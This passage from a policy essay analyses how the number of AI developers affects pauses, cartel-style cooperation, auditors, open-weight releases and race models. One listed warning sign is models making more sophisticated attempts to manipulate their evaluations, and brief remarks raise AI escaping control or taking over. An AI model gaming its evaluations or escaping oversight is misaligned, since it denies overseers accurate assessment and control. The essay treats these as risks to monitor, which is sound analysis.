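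Retaliation over AI could easily have the same result. If one developer secretly broke a pause, the others' obvious response would be to resume training too, which would end the pause and bring back the danger that prompted it. A penalty aimed only at the offender, such as refusing to sell it computing power, avoids this. But the supplier then loses a customer while every party benefits from the deterrent, so punishment is itself a public good. A party that shirks halves the penalty when two are supposed to punish a third, but reduces it by only 7% when fourteen are supposed to punish a fifteenth, so in the larger group it may well leave the job to the others.

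### How patient the parties must be

Economists' most complete analysis of how the number of actors affects the temptation to cheat is of cartels, in which rival firms agree to keep prices high. Courts don't enforce these agreements, so firms keep to them only because they expect future profits from doing so.

Suppose *n* equal firms sell the same product and together earn a profit of 1 per period while they all keep to the agreed price. Each earns 1/*n*. A firm that cuts its price slightly takes every customer and earns the full 1, but only for one period. The others then start a price war, and nobody earns anything again. Let *δ* be the weight a firm gives to next period's profit relative to this period's, so that with a *δ* of 0.9 a dollar next period is worth 90 cents now. A firm that keeps to the agreement can expect

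(1/*n*)(1 + *δ* + *δ*² + …) = 1/[*n*(1 − *δ*)].

Cheating brings it 1. Keeping to the agreement is therefore at least as good whenever

*δ* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

Two firms need to give future profit a weight of at least 0.5 to keep cooperating, five need at least 0.8 and ten need at least 0.9. A firm that cheats always takes the whole market, but each firm's share of the cooperative profit shrinks as others join, so the members have to be more patient.

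If the firms are unequal, one with a share *s* of the profit needs a weight of at least 1 − *s* to cooperate. In a cartel with shares of 50%, 45% and 5%, the two large firms would cooperate at weights of 0.5 and 0.55, but the small one needs 0.95. The smallest share therefore determines the weight needed for the whole group to cooperate. Small entrants are the most likely to break away, because they lose little if cooperation ends and could win almost the whole market. A trailing AI developer is in a similar position if it could take the lead while the leaders paused.

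That assumes the small firm could serve the whole market. If the firm with 5% has only enough capacity to double its sales, cheating brings it 10% for one period, and it will cooperate at a weight of just 0.5. So a small AI developer is a serious threat to an agreement only if it has the computing power to exploit the others' restraint.

A period in this model is the time between a firm cheating and the others responding. Better monitoring shortens it, which makes cooperation easier to sustain. Suppose firms give profits a year from now 0.8 times the weight of profits today. If they need a year to catch a cheat, up to five equal firms can cooperate. If they need two years, the weight falls to 0.64 and only two can. If they need three months, it rises to about 0.946 and up to eighteen can. Faster detection could therefore offset a large increase in the number of developers.

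Cooperation is harder to sustain when the race might end soon. If a developer thinks there is a 30% chance each year that somebody will win outright and make later profits irrelevant, it can't give next year's profits more than 0.7 times the weight of this year's, however patient it is. If cheating takes a year to detect, three equal firms could still cooperate, since they need a weight of at least 0.67, but four could not, since they need at least 0.75.

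### What oligopoly experiments find

*Two are few and four are many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2004) reports the experiments on competing firms mentioned earlier. In the usual design, the price falls as the firms' total output rises. Total output below the Nash equilibrium is a sign of collusion, and output above it is a sign of fierce competition. By this measure, more of the two-firm markets than of the four-firm markets counted as collusive.

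Hanaki and Masiliūnas (2021), in *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, repeated the comparison with students in Nice, using 18 two-firm markets and 15 four-firm markets over 20 rounds. Pairs produced 2% more than the equilibrium level, and groups of four produced 30% more. On average, the pairs competed less fiercely than the groups of four, but they weren't really colluding.

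More practice seems to help firms collude only when there are two of them. Earlier researchers found that players gradually became more collusive over 1,200 rounds. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth replicated this in two-firm markets, but none of their four-firm markets became permanently collusive, and average output in those markets stayed above the equilibrium level.

Hanaki and Masiliūnas suspected that the effect of numbers came from the standard design, in which adding firms also makes collusion less attractive relative to cheating. Their payoffs imply that, to sustain collusion, firms expecting to meet indefinitely would need a weight on the future of 0.53 in a two-firm market and 0.61 in a four-firm one. The increase is smaller than in the price-cutting model because a firm that raises its output doesn't capture the whole market. They then designed a second set of markets in which each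 firm's price depended on the average output of its rivals instead of their total output, which kept the rewards for colluding and cheating the same regardless of the number of firms. In these markets, output was 98%, 99% and 100% of the equilibrium level with two, three and four firms, and the effect of numbers disappeared.

In these markets, individual players in pairs still chose output near the collusive level more often than those in groups of four, on average in 5.8 of the 20 rounds compared with 3.0. But pairs also varied more toward higher output, so their average output was no lower than that of groups of four.

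The result resembles what Isaac and colleagues found when they held the return from a public good constant, and it has the same limitation. In a real race, adding a developer nearly always changes the incentives too, so large numbers aren't harmless. But negotiators may be able to achieve as much by reducing the gains from cheating as by limiting the number of parties. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) also concentrates on incentives, and lists five things that help AI companies cooperate: trust, large shared gains from cooperating, small losses for a company that shows restraint when others don't, small gains from exploiting others' restraint, and large shared losses if everyone cuts corners. The number of companies isn't on the list, although it probably affects trust and the gains from cheating.

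### Central bodies instead of pairs

Fifteen parties that watch each other form 105 pairs. If they all deal with one central body instead, they have only 15 relationships to manage. Oye recommends arrangements of this kind, which political scientists call regimes. During the Cold War, Japan and the members of NATO used a committee called CoCom to agree on a list of banned exports, to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet Union. The list made it fairly clear what counted as a breach, so no member had to retaliate over goods that weren't on it. Oye adds that collective enforcement lets a group punish only the violator, which solves the problem of the twenty prisoners.

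States seem to choose institutions partly for how well they enforce agreements. Koremenos and colleagues note that the countries that generate most patents moved the issue from the World Intellectual Property Organization, the obvious place to deal with it, to the World Trade Organization because the WTO was better at enforcement.

Large groups have also found ways to make decisions. *Multilateralism with small and large numbers* (Kahler, 1992) examines cases such as trade talks, the law of the sea and ozone protection, along with methods such as weighted voting and delegation. The International Monetary Fund keeps the price of admission low enough for poor countries to join but gives the largest contributors the most votes, so it can have many members without giving each one a veto.

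Such bodies are hardest to create where states most need them because, as Oye concedes, building and running one itself takes an extraordinary degree of cooperation. In the 2026 paper, Kahler is also more pessimistic about whether powerful members will respect them. Nationalist leaders who face few checks at home have made their countries' international commitments much less credible, and Kahler thinks this matters more than whether the world has one, two or several great powers. An agreement between two such leaders could be less reliable than one among a dozen governments with stable bureaucracies.

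### A common auditor for AI developers

In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett applied the idea of a central body to AI companies. Under their scheme, frontier models would undergo tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone develop a biological weapon. If a model failed, its developer would stop training and deploying it and similar models. Other developers would learn of the failure and pause similar work. The first developer would then investigate and add safeguards, and everyone would resume only once the model met a safety threshold. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of this scheme, which the last column of the table applies to fifteen developers.

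| Version | What commits developers | Who checks compliance | Checking relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers | None |
| Pausing agreement | A contract among developers | The other developers | 105 |
| Mutual auditor | Contracts with one auditor | The auditor | 15 |
| Pausing requirement | Law | A regulator | 15 |

They find the mutual auditor especially promising. It would apply the same tests and thresholds to everyone, would be less biased than a company judging its own models, and could check compliance to some extent because it would have access to their models. Developers could also hire different auditors so they wouldn't have to agree on one. But the auditors would then struggle to agree on a common threshold for danger, and companies that had fallen behind might try to trigger a pause to catch up.

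Alaga and Schuett doubt that developers would readily give one auditor so much power, since a pause could cost a developer billions of dollars. They also see antitrust law as an obstacle. An auditor can test only the models it knows about, so a company could cheat by training one in secret.

Even with a central auditor, adding developers makes pauses more frequent, because under this scheme one developer's failure interrupts the work of all the others. If each has a 5% chance per year of failing a test, a group of three faces a 14% chance of at least one pause, and a group of fifteen a 54% chance. Careful developers in a larger group would therefore be interrupted more often by other companies' failures, and would have more reason to leave. Limiting each pause to similar models should help, but the proposal leaves open how to define "similar", and that could produce the kind of dispute over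 breaches that Oye described.

### Warning signs between rival states

A contract with an auditor is of little use between governments, because no court can bind them. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that the two countries could still agree on when to slow down, even if they never agreed on how fast AI should develop. They would choose warning signs in advance, and would slow or stop specified development steps when those signs showed danger approaching faster than safeguards could keep up. The proposed signs include a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their evaluations, sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber capabilities, unusual increases in computing use, and practices that make it harder for humans to see what AI systems are doing.

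Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible, but argues that each side would have an interest in complying if cheating were easy enough to detect and its consequences serious enough. In the cartel model, the parties also don't need to trust each other if they can catch a breach quickly and respond to it.

The proposal's main weakness is that most of these signs are hard to see from outside a company. A foreign government might notice a huge increase in computing use, but it can't easily tell how much of a lab's research is done by AI. Evaluators working inside the labs could find out. But, as Wagman points out, Washington still wouldn't know whether Beijing is complying, or Beijing whether an American lab has carried on in secret.

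Computing use is also where governments have come closest to a common standard. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, reports that South Korea's rules use roughly 10²⁶ calculations as a reference point for high-performance systems, and that a Chinese framework has a special tier near the same number. A shared number is a useful start, but it identifies large models, which are not necessarily dangerous.

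Wagman (2026), in *The Pope and Anthropic agree*, recommends the Financial Action Task Force as a model for enforcement. The task force, created in 1989 to fight money laundering (*New Multilateralism*, 2021), combines common standards with expert reviews and penalties for countries that fall short. It has clearly coped with large numbers, since more than 120 countries have adopted its framework for cryptocurrencies. Wagman, who chaired its risk group, says the task force changed behaviour at scale but doesn't estimate how much crime it prevented. Governments also give up less by meeting its standards than they would by pausing AI, because few states see money laundering as a source of military advantage.

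### Whether verification costs rise per party or per data centre

Wagman rejects the comparison with nuclear arms control. Nuclear weapons came from state programmes with identifiable facilities and tests that other countries could verify, whereas private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure around the world. How much this difference matters depends partly on whether verification costs rise with the number of parties or the number of data centres.

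Monitoring probably costs more with each additional party and each additional site. Every new party needs its own agreement, and inspectors have to read its records and interview its staff. Every new site needs visits or equipment to check what its chips are doing. Suppose, with invented figures, that an inspectorate costs 20 a year to run, plus 2 for each party and 5 for each data centre. Monitoring three developers with 40 data centres would cost 226. If twelve more developers joined but rented space in the same 40 data centres, the cost would rise by only about a tenth, to 250. If each of the twelve instead brought five data centres of its own, the cost would more than double, to 550.

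A developer that rents computing power adds less to the cost of inspection than one that builds its own data centres, but renting makes breaches harder to attribute, since inspectors have to work out which tenant is running what. A new state is likely to add more to the cost than a new company, because it may have its own data centres and secrecy laws, and may refuse to accept inspectors whom its rivals trust.

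The difficulty of monitoring also depends on the agreement's aim. To enforce a pause at the frontier, inspectors could concentrate on sites large enough for the biggest training runs. The cost of shared safety tests would depend more on how many models each company develops. If the aim is to control open-weight models after their release, counting sites or models doesn't help much, because people can run copies on hardware that no inspector knows about.

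## When a single holdout defeats an agreement

One developer that publishes a dangerous model can undo the caution of all the others, whereas the safety research some labs have done isn't lost when another lab neglects it. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, traced differences like this to the way individual efforts combine. Economists had usually treated the amount of a public good as the sum of members' contributions, but Hirshleifer described two alternatives. The smallest contribution sets the level of a weakest-link good for everyone, while the largest sets the level of a best-effort good, which Hirshleifer called "best-shot".

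Varian uses city walls as an example in *System Reliability and Free Riding*. If all the builders work on one wall, its strength may depend on the sum of their efforts. If the wall's height varies, attackers will come over the lowest stretch. If there are several walls, only the highest matters.

Suppose three builders put in efforts of 2, 5 and 9, and a fourth joins with an effort of 1. The sum rises from 16 to 17, the smallest effort falls from 2 to 1, and the largest stays at 9. If the others don't change their efforts, a newcomer can't reduce the sum or the maximum, and can't raise the minimum.

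In Varian's model, however, group size doesn't affect the level of a weakest-link good if all members have the same costs and benefits. If members differ, the level falls as the group grows, because a larger group is more likely to include someone whose costs are unusually high. A single new developer that thinks the danger is imaginary could therefore do a lot of harm, even if adding twelve developers much like the existing three might do none.

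Free riding is also less tempting with a weakest-link good, since a member that shirks lowers the level for itself too. Hirshleifer thought this helped explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when survival may depend on everybody doing their part. With a best-effort good, members are more likely to wait for somebody else to act. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) confirmed both predictions in experiments, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*. So adding members doesn't directly harm a best-effort good, but it gives each member another person to wait for.

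### Sorting the aims of AI agreements

Progress in safety research depends mostly on the combined effort of all labs. If the field needs one decisive method, progress depends more on the most successful lab, and each extra lab adds another chance of finding that method. But a method protects people only where developers use it. If one badly built system could cause a catastrophe, adoption is a weakest-link problem, in which a single holdout can put everyone at risk.

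Defensive tools, such as a program that finds and repairs software flaws, are best-effort goods, because everyone can use the best one. But each user has to install it, and a hospital that never updates its software stays exposed however good the tool is.

Preventing the release of a dangerous open-weight model is almost a pure weakest-link good. If fourteen developers keep such a model private and the fifteenth publishes one, anyone with the hardware can run it.

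A pause at the frontier is harder to classify. If a distant follower ignores it, the leaders' restraint still delays the most advanced systems, by at most the follower's lag. Cornes (2007) uses the term "weaker-link" for goods between a sum and a strict minimum, where low contributions matter most but the others still count. A pause seems to fit that description, and it gets closer to a strict weakest link as the follower's lag shrinks.

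### Pairs and large groups in the laboratory

Even if nobody wants to cheat, a weakest-link agreement can fail because members doubt one another. The best-known evidence comes from *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990). *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) describes the design. In each round, students at Texas A&M University chose an effort level from 1 to 7 without talking to each other. Each player earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times their own effort.

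Each player earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1. A player who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 earned only 10 cents. This is an assurance game with seven levels of effort instead of two.

| Setting | Result |
|---|---|
| Groups of 14 to 16 | 72% at the lowest effort within 10 rounds |
| Same groups, effort made free | 96% at the highest effort by round 5 |
| Same groups, cost restored | 84% at the lowest effort within 5 rounds |
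| Fixed pairs | 90% at the highest effort within 7 rounds |
| Pairs reshuffled every round | No clear trend |

Large groups and fixed pairs ended at opposite extremes even though they faced the same payoffs. The confidence a player needs in the others helps explain why. If a player expects each of the others to choose either 7 or 1, choosing 7 is worth the risk only if there is at least a 50% chance that all of them choose 7. A player with one partner needs to be 50% confident in that partner, while a player in a group of fifteen needs to be about 95% confident in each of the other fourteen.

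The reshuffled pairs were as small as the fixed ones but never settled on high effort. Small numbers seem to have helped mainly when players kept meeting the same partner, as governments and AI companies do, and could build trust. Transparency may help less than one would hope. In most of these experiments players learned only the lowest effort in the group, but announcing everyone's choices seemed to make little difference.

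Varian's analysis suggests two remedies. If one of two parties moves first and the other can see the move, both should reach the best level they could sustain, because the leader knows the follower will match it. A legal standard of care can also help by telling everyone which level to aim for and making only those who fall short pay for a failure. A common safety test before release could serve the same purpose for AI developers. Other experimenters have had some success by starting with small groups and expanding them slowly.

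### The unilateralist's curse

The students at least agreed on which outcome was best. AI developers often disagree about whether releasing a particular model would do any harm, which creates a problem even when they all mean well. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine several agents who care only about the common good and can each take an action that affects everyone. Each agent acts if it estimates that the action's value is positive. If the action is in fact harmful, one over-optimistic agent is enough to make it happen.

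In their example, the action's true value is −1 and each agent's estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Each agent then has a 16% chance of mistaking the action for a good one. With four agents, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 50%. With fifteen, it is over 90%.

The dispute over AI models has a close historical parallel in the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, only four governments are thought to have known how the bomb works, and each had decided to keep it secret. The staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, believed that secrecy was fuelling the Cold War, so they pieced the mechanism together and published it.

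If each actor independently has a 5% chance of acting, the chance that at least one does is about 14% for 3 actors, 40% for 10 and 79% for 30. These figures mirror the earlier ones for a treaty that needs every party's consent. Bostrom and colleagues treat the two problems as equivalent, because a single veto can block a good initiative just as a single actor can launch a bad one.

Those percentages assume that the actors judge independently, but developers read the same research and could run the same tests. Suppose the shared evidence is equally likely to be reassuring, in which case each developer has a 10% chance of releasing a model, or alarming, in which case none would. Each developer's overall chance is still 5%, but the chance of at least one release among 30 developers falls from 79% to 48%. With three developers, it hardly changes. If all developers always made the same decision,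 the chance would be 5% however many there were. Sharing evidence therefore helps most when there are many developers, although that is also when it is hardest to organise.

They also assume that everyone is equally able to act. If only four of the 30 can build the model in question, the chance of a release is 19%, and it rises as the others catch up. Developers may also differ in their willingness to publish. If one of ten developers has a 50% chance of publishing and the other nine never would, the average is still 5%, but the chance of a release is 50%, compared with 40% if all ten were alike. However, negotiators would then have only one developer to win over.

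Real developers also care about more than the common good. A company that sells access to a closed model has a commercial reason to keep it private, while a company that is behind its competitors may publish its model to win users. So the 5% could be much too high for some developers and much too low for others.

An actor that understands the curse can correct for it by demanding more evidence before acting. In one version of the model, an actor should go ahead only if its estimate of the value is more than 0.54 standard deviations above zero when one other actor could act, and more than 1 when three others could. A majority vote also works well. Scientists have sometimes shown this kind of restraint. In 1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop recombinant DNA research until they could discuss its safety, and the moratorium held until the Asilomar conference the following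 February.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history doesn't support such deference, and quotes Bostrom and colleagues conceding this. Daniel Ellsberg, for instance, would probably have lost a vote among the officials who could have leaked the Pentagon Papers. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember mavericks' successes better than their failures, and that the curse may have done some good by offsetting too much deference to authority. The objection is fair against a general rule of conformity, but it is weaker when a mistake is both very harmful and irreversible, because there is then no chance to learn from it.

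### What a third developer adds

Developers sometimes defend a risky project by saying that others will create most of the danger anyway. The forum post *Marginal risk is BS* criticizes this reasoning, but a reader replied with a calculation that seems to support it. The calculation assumes that each developer has an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone, and that the first to succeed has only a 10% chance of having made it safe. The risk of catastrophe is then 72% with one developer, 86.4% with two, and 89.28% with three. The third developer adds just 2.88 percentage points, and a fourth would add about 0.6.

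Later entrants add so little risk because it is already near its maximum. With the 2% annual accident risk used earlier, the third developer would add almost as much as the first. The post gives a similar example, in which ten companies each raise the risk by 1% a month, or about 10% together.

The calculation also leaves out coordination. The third developer adds 2.88 points to the danger if the other two go ahead. If the other two have agreed to stop, it adds 72 points and restores about four fifths of the original danger. A company that is nearly irrelevant without an agreement can therefore be decisive once there is one, so the calculation is a poor guide to whom negotiators can leave out.

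The calculation also leaves out two effects. Developers use similar technology, so their failures are probably correlated, which would make an extra developer matter less. An extra rival might also make everyone less careful, an effect that race models study, which would make that rival matter more, but the calculation fixes the chance of a safe result at 10%. According to another comment in the discussion, a developer facing odds this bad would hardly want to go ahead even alone. If developers believed the numbers, they would be in an assurance game rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

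### Why publication is the hard case

A developer can't take back a model it has published, whereas a firm that breaks a cartel can raise its price again and a lab that breaks a pause can stop training. Rapid detection, though important for sustaining a cartel, is of little use here. Tit-for-tat is of little use too, because a rival that retaliated by publishing its own dangerous model would make things worse. A penalty can work only by deterring the release.

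The parties don't even agree that publishing a powerful model is a breach. On 22 July 2026, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, and that critics saw a commercial motive. Five days later, Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) listed OpenAI among dozens of companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Google, that had signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. The release of Kimi K3 had prompted the letter, which Anthropic had not signed.

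The letter, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, argues that open weights let many outsiders examine a model, find its flaws and develop safeguards. Some evidence suggests that they also help defenders. When attackers targeted Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, it could not use OpenAI's or Anthropic's frontier models to defend itself and turned to Chinese ones. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* attributes this to the Trump administration, which had made the American companies limit their models' cyber capabilities as a condition of release. The defenders' problem was real, even though Platformer regards the industry alliance that followed as mostly a lobbying effort. Publishing a model can therefore contribute to a best-effort good, by giving defenders a tool, while breaking a weakest-link one.

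Anthropic accepts part of this. In a July 2026 statement, it called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and denied that it had ever wanted to ban all open-weight models. It proposed mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and admitted that the tests would work only if they were global and included China. Amodei thinks this may be possible for biological weapons, because China also has an interest in preventing them. The disagreement is then largely about what level of capability is dangerous and who decides. The unilateralist's curse applies to these judgements, because without an agreed threshold the most optimistic developer in effect sets one for everyone.

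### Tolerating a holdout

If someone will publish eventually, preparing for that may be better than insisting on unanimity. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that controlling which systems people develop and how they spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that societies should also work on reducing the harm those systems would do.

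*Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (Toner, 2025) argues that a regime that tried to keep a dangerous capability scarce forever would have to watch more and more people, and would work less and less well. Building the best model keeps getting more expensive, but matching any fixed level of capability gets much cheaper. Something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a good gaming chip a couple of years later. Toner proposes treating the gap between the frontier and widely available models as an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. Defenders could use it to strengthen critical infrastructure, screen orders for synthetic DNA or stockpile protective equipment.

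Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* takes a similar view of a possible AI takeover. It estimates that open models are about six months behind the leading closed models and expects that, if those closed models were safe, they could use the time to warn people and prepare.

Whether six months is enough depends on the defence. A software fix that takes four months to find and install would be ready before the holdout catches up, but a defence that takes two years would leave defenders exposed for eighteen months. The measured lag in cyber skills, roughly four to seven months, may be long enough to repair widely used software, but probably not the neglected systems of every hospital and power company. The problem looks worse in biology, where Anthropic worries that capable models could quickly turn widely available materials into pandemic-level viruses, while defending against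 them would take years even in the best case.

Defenders can gain time by starting earlier. Toner recommends better forecasts of dangerous capabilities and limited efforts to delay their spread. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan point out that a biological attack also requires materials, equipment and practical skill, which governments can begin to control now. They think restrictions on models can gain a few months at most, and conclude that resilience is urgent. But the short lag also leaves less time to become resilient.

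Kapoor and Narayanan concede that resilience needs action from far more actors than restricting models does, and that the American government has been poor at organising it. But in much of this work, each actor's effort adds to the total, and no single laggard can undo everyone else's progress. A hospital that secures its systems, for example, is safer whether or not the next one does the same. Thousands of such efforts could be easier to sustain than an agreement among fifteen developers that any one of them could wreck.

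Toner doesn't extend the argument to AI systems that escape human control, and doubts that adaptation would keep up if progress were extremely fast. The argument also doesn't make a holdout tolerable during a long pause. The buffer exists only while the leading developers are ahead, so if they stop and a developer six months behind keeps going, defenders lose a month of warning with every month of the pause.

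## What AI race models say about the number of teams

An extra rival may also make every other developer less careful, an effect that the calculation about a third developer did not include. Researchers study this effect with race models, in which teams compete to build a powerful AI first and can speed up by taking fewer precautions. Adding teams increases the danger in most of these models, though the reason differs between models.

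### A race to build the first AI

Several later models build on the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In that model, each of *n* teams has a random capability between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

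Dropping every precaution gains a team at most one point, so *µ* measures how much capability matters compared with recklessness. If *µ* is 1, the weakest possible team can match the strongest by abandoning safety, but if *µ* is 6, doing so makes up for only a small part of the possible differences in capability.

A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is the level of enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

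Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *s* to it and losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, a difference of *es*, so it gains *εes*/*µ*. But it might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it is now more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it *ε*/*n*. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost:

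*es*/*µ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *µ*/(*en*).

The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − *µ*/(*en*) when *µ* is below *en*, and zero otherwise. With *e* and *µ* both equal to 1, it is 50% for two teams, 67% for three and 80% for five.

In this calculation, adding a rival team lowers what a team expects to lose by cutting a corner, but doesn't change what it gains. A team's own precautions matter only if it wins, and it is less likely to win against more rivals. Each further team also adds less risk than the one before.

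If each team knows its own capability *x* but not the others', it chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1. Strong teams can afford precautions and weak ones gamble. The most capable team always wins, and the risk of disaster is

1 − *µn*/[(*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)] if *µ* < *en* − *e* + 1,

(*en* − *e* + 1)ⁿ/[(*n* + 1)*µ*ⁿ] otherwise.

If every team's capability is public, the result depends on the capability gap *Δ* between the best two teams. The leader can set its safety level as high as *Δ*/*e*, again up to 1, before the runner-up finds it worthwhile to compete by taking more risk. The overall risk is then 1 − *µ*/[*e*(*n* + 1)] if *µ* is below *e*, and that amount plus (*µ* − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/[*e*(*n* + 1)*µ*ⁿ] if *µ* is larger.

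The table applies these formulas. Each cell gives the risk with two teams and then with five.

| What teams know | *e* = 1, *µ* = 1 | *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 1 | *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50%, 80% | 0%, 60% | 0%, 0% |
| Only their own | 67%, 83% | 56%, 72% | 2.1%, 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 67%, 83% | 42%, 67% | 8%, 19% |

### When more teams make the winner safer

In one cell of the table, five teams are safer than two. Armstrong and colleagues report this reversal, which occurs when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than recklessness.

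With *µ* at 6 and *e* at 0.5, a team in a two-team race takes risks only if its capability is below 1.5. In a five-team race the cutoff is 3, so no team is less reckless and many are more so. But the most capable team wins, so the winner is reckless only if all the teams fall below the cutoff. The chance of that is (1.5/6)², or 6.3%, with two teams and (3/6)⁵, or 3.1%, with five. Even then, the best of five weak teams is usually proportionally closer to the cutoff than the better of two. The average risk in those cases is one third with two teams and one sixth with five. Multiplying the chance by the average risk gives the 2.1% and 0.5% in the table. When *µ* is only 1, all teams are below the cutoff in both races, so extra teams just make everyone more reckless.

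With enmity at 0.5, five teams are safer than two once *µ* passes about 3.8, but nobody knows what *µ* is for real AI development. This result also requires that teams not know one another's capability. AI developers can test their rivals' released models and compare scores within days, so their situation is closer to the case where everyone's capability is public, in which adding teams always increases the danger.

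### One unsafe team can win

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) reached a more pessimistic result in *To regulate or not* by assuming that teams that ignore safety win races. Such a team develops faster by some factor *v* and spends nothing on precautions, but with probability *p* it suffers a setback that wipes out its gains. The teams belong to a large population and tend to copy whichever strategy earns the most, rather than calculating an equilibrium. Some are always safe, some are never safe, and some start safe but stop if anyone else in their race is unsafe.

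If the race is short, so that the final prize matters most, teams earn more on average when all are safe than when all are unsafe, provided that *p* is above 1 − 1/*v*. But safe behaviour tends to take over the population only if

*p* > 1 − 1/(*vNH*),

where *N* is the number of teams in each race and *H* is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*N*. Between these two thresholds, all the teams would be better off being safe, but they end up unsafe.

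If ignoring safety makes a team 1.5 times as fast, this zone starts at a setback risk of 33%. Its upper limit is 78% with two teams, 88% with three, 94% with five and almost 99% with fifteen. The lower limit stays the same because it comes only from comparing everyone being safe with everyone being unsafe.

Larger groups do worse because they are more likely to contain at least one unsafe team, which then wins. This resembles the unilateralist's curse, except that the unsafe team takes risks to win the prize, not because it has misjudged anything.

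So the effect of adding teams depends partly on who tends to win. An extra team makes a careful winner more likely if the most capable team wins, because a strong team can be careful and still win, but it makes a careless winner more likely if the most reckless team wins. Both effects probably occur in AI, since a lab needs talent and computing power to compete at all but can still gain a few weeks by skipping tests.

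Han and colleagues judge what is better for everyone by the developers' average earnings, with no allowance for harm to the public. Their low-risk zone, where they would let developers rush, is therefore hard to apply to a technology that could injure outsiders. In long races, where everyday revenue matters more than the final prize, adding teams again widens the zone of conflict, but there the problem is that developers are too cautious to maximise their earnings.

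### Luck and uneven connections

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped the assumption that the highest score always wins. They added decisiveness, which measures how much a small lead improves a competitor's chance of winning. When decisiveness is low, luck largely determines the winner, so competitors gain little by cutting corners. Races usually become more dangerous as decisiveness rises.

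Decisiveness also changes the effect of information. Rivals that know each other's strength may relax if they are far apart, or cut corners if they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is more dangerous than secrecy only in highly decisive races. They illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s, when the United States thought it was far behind and built rapidly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4.

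Their model has only two states, so it doesn't directly test the effect of the number of teams. It casts some doubt on the reversal, because a weak and careless team can sometimes win by luck. They also consider races in which the loser's tests can also cause a disaster. Each state then controls only part of the risk, and both take fewer precautions. With fifteen developers, each would control a much smaller part, so this effect would probably be stronger.

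In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) modelled populations of up to about a thousand teams, arranged in networks where each team raced only against its neighbours. When all teams had the same number of neighbours, the network structure made almost no difference. When a few teams had many neighbours and most had few, unsafe development became much rarer. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that regulators could therefore change the behaviour of a whole population by influencing a minority of teams. This may be useful for regulating the thousands of firms that build products on AI models, but there are too few frontier developers to form such a network.

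### Newer models

Recent models allow for a catastrophe that would hurt every developer, whoever caused it. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. Spreading the same total over more firms shifts it towards speed and raises the risk of catastrophe. With few enough firms, each expects to gain from achieving artificial general intelligence (AGI). Above a critical number, they keep racing even though they expect achieving AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) at the University of Chicago that a firm may as well try to win, because a catastrophe would hit it whether or not it took part.

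A similar mechanism can operate with only two players. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the harm from a shared catastrophe cancels out when each player compares moving first with letting a rival do so. This holds for any number of players, so reducing the number would not remove the problem.

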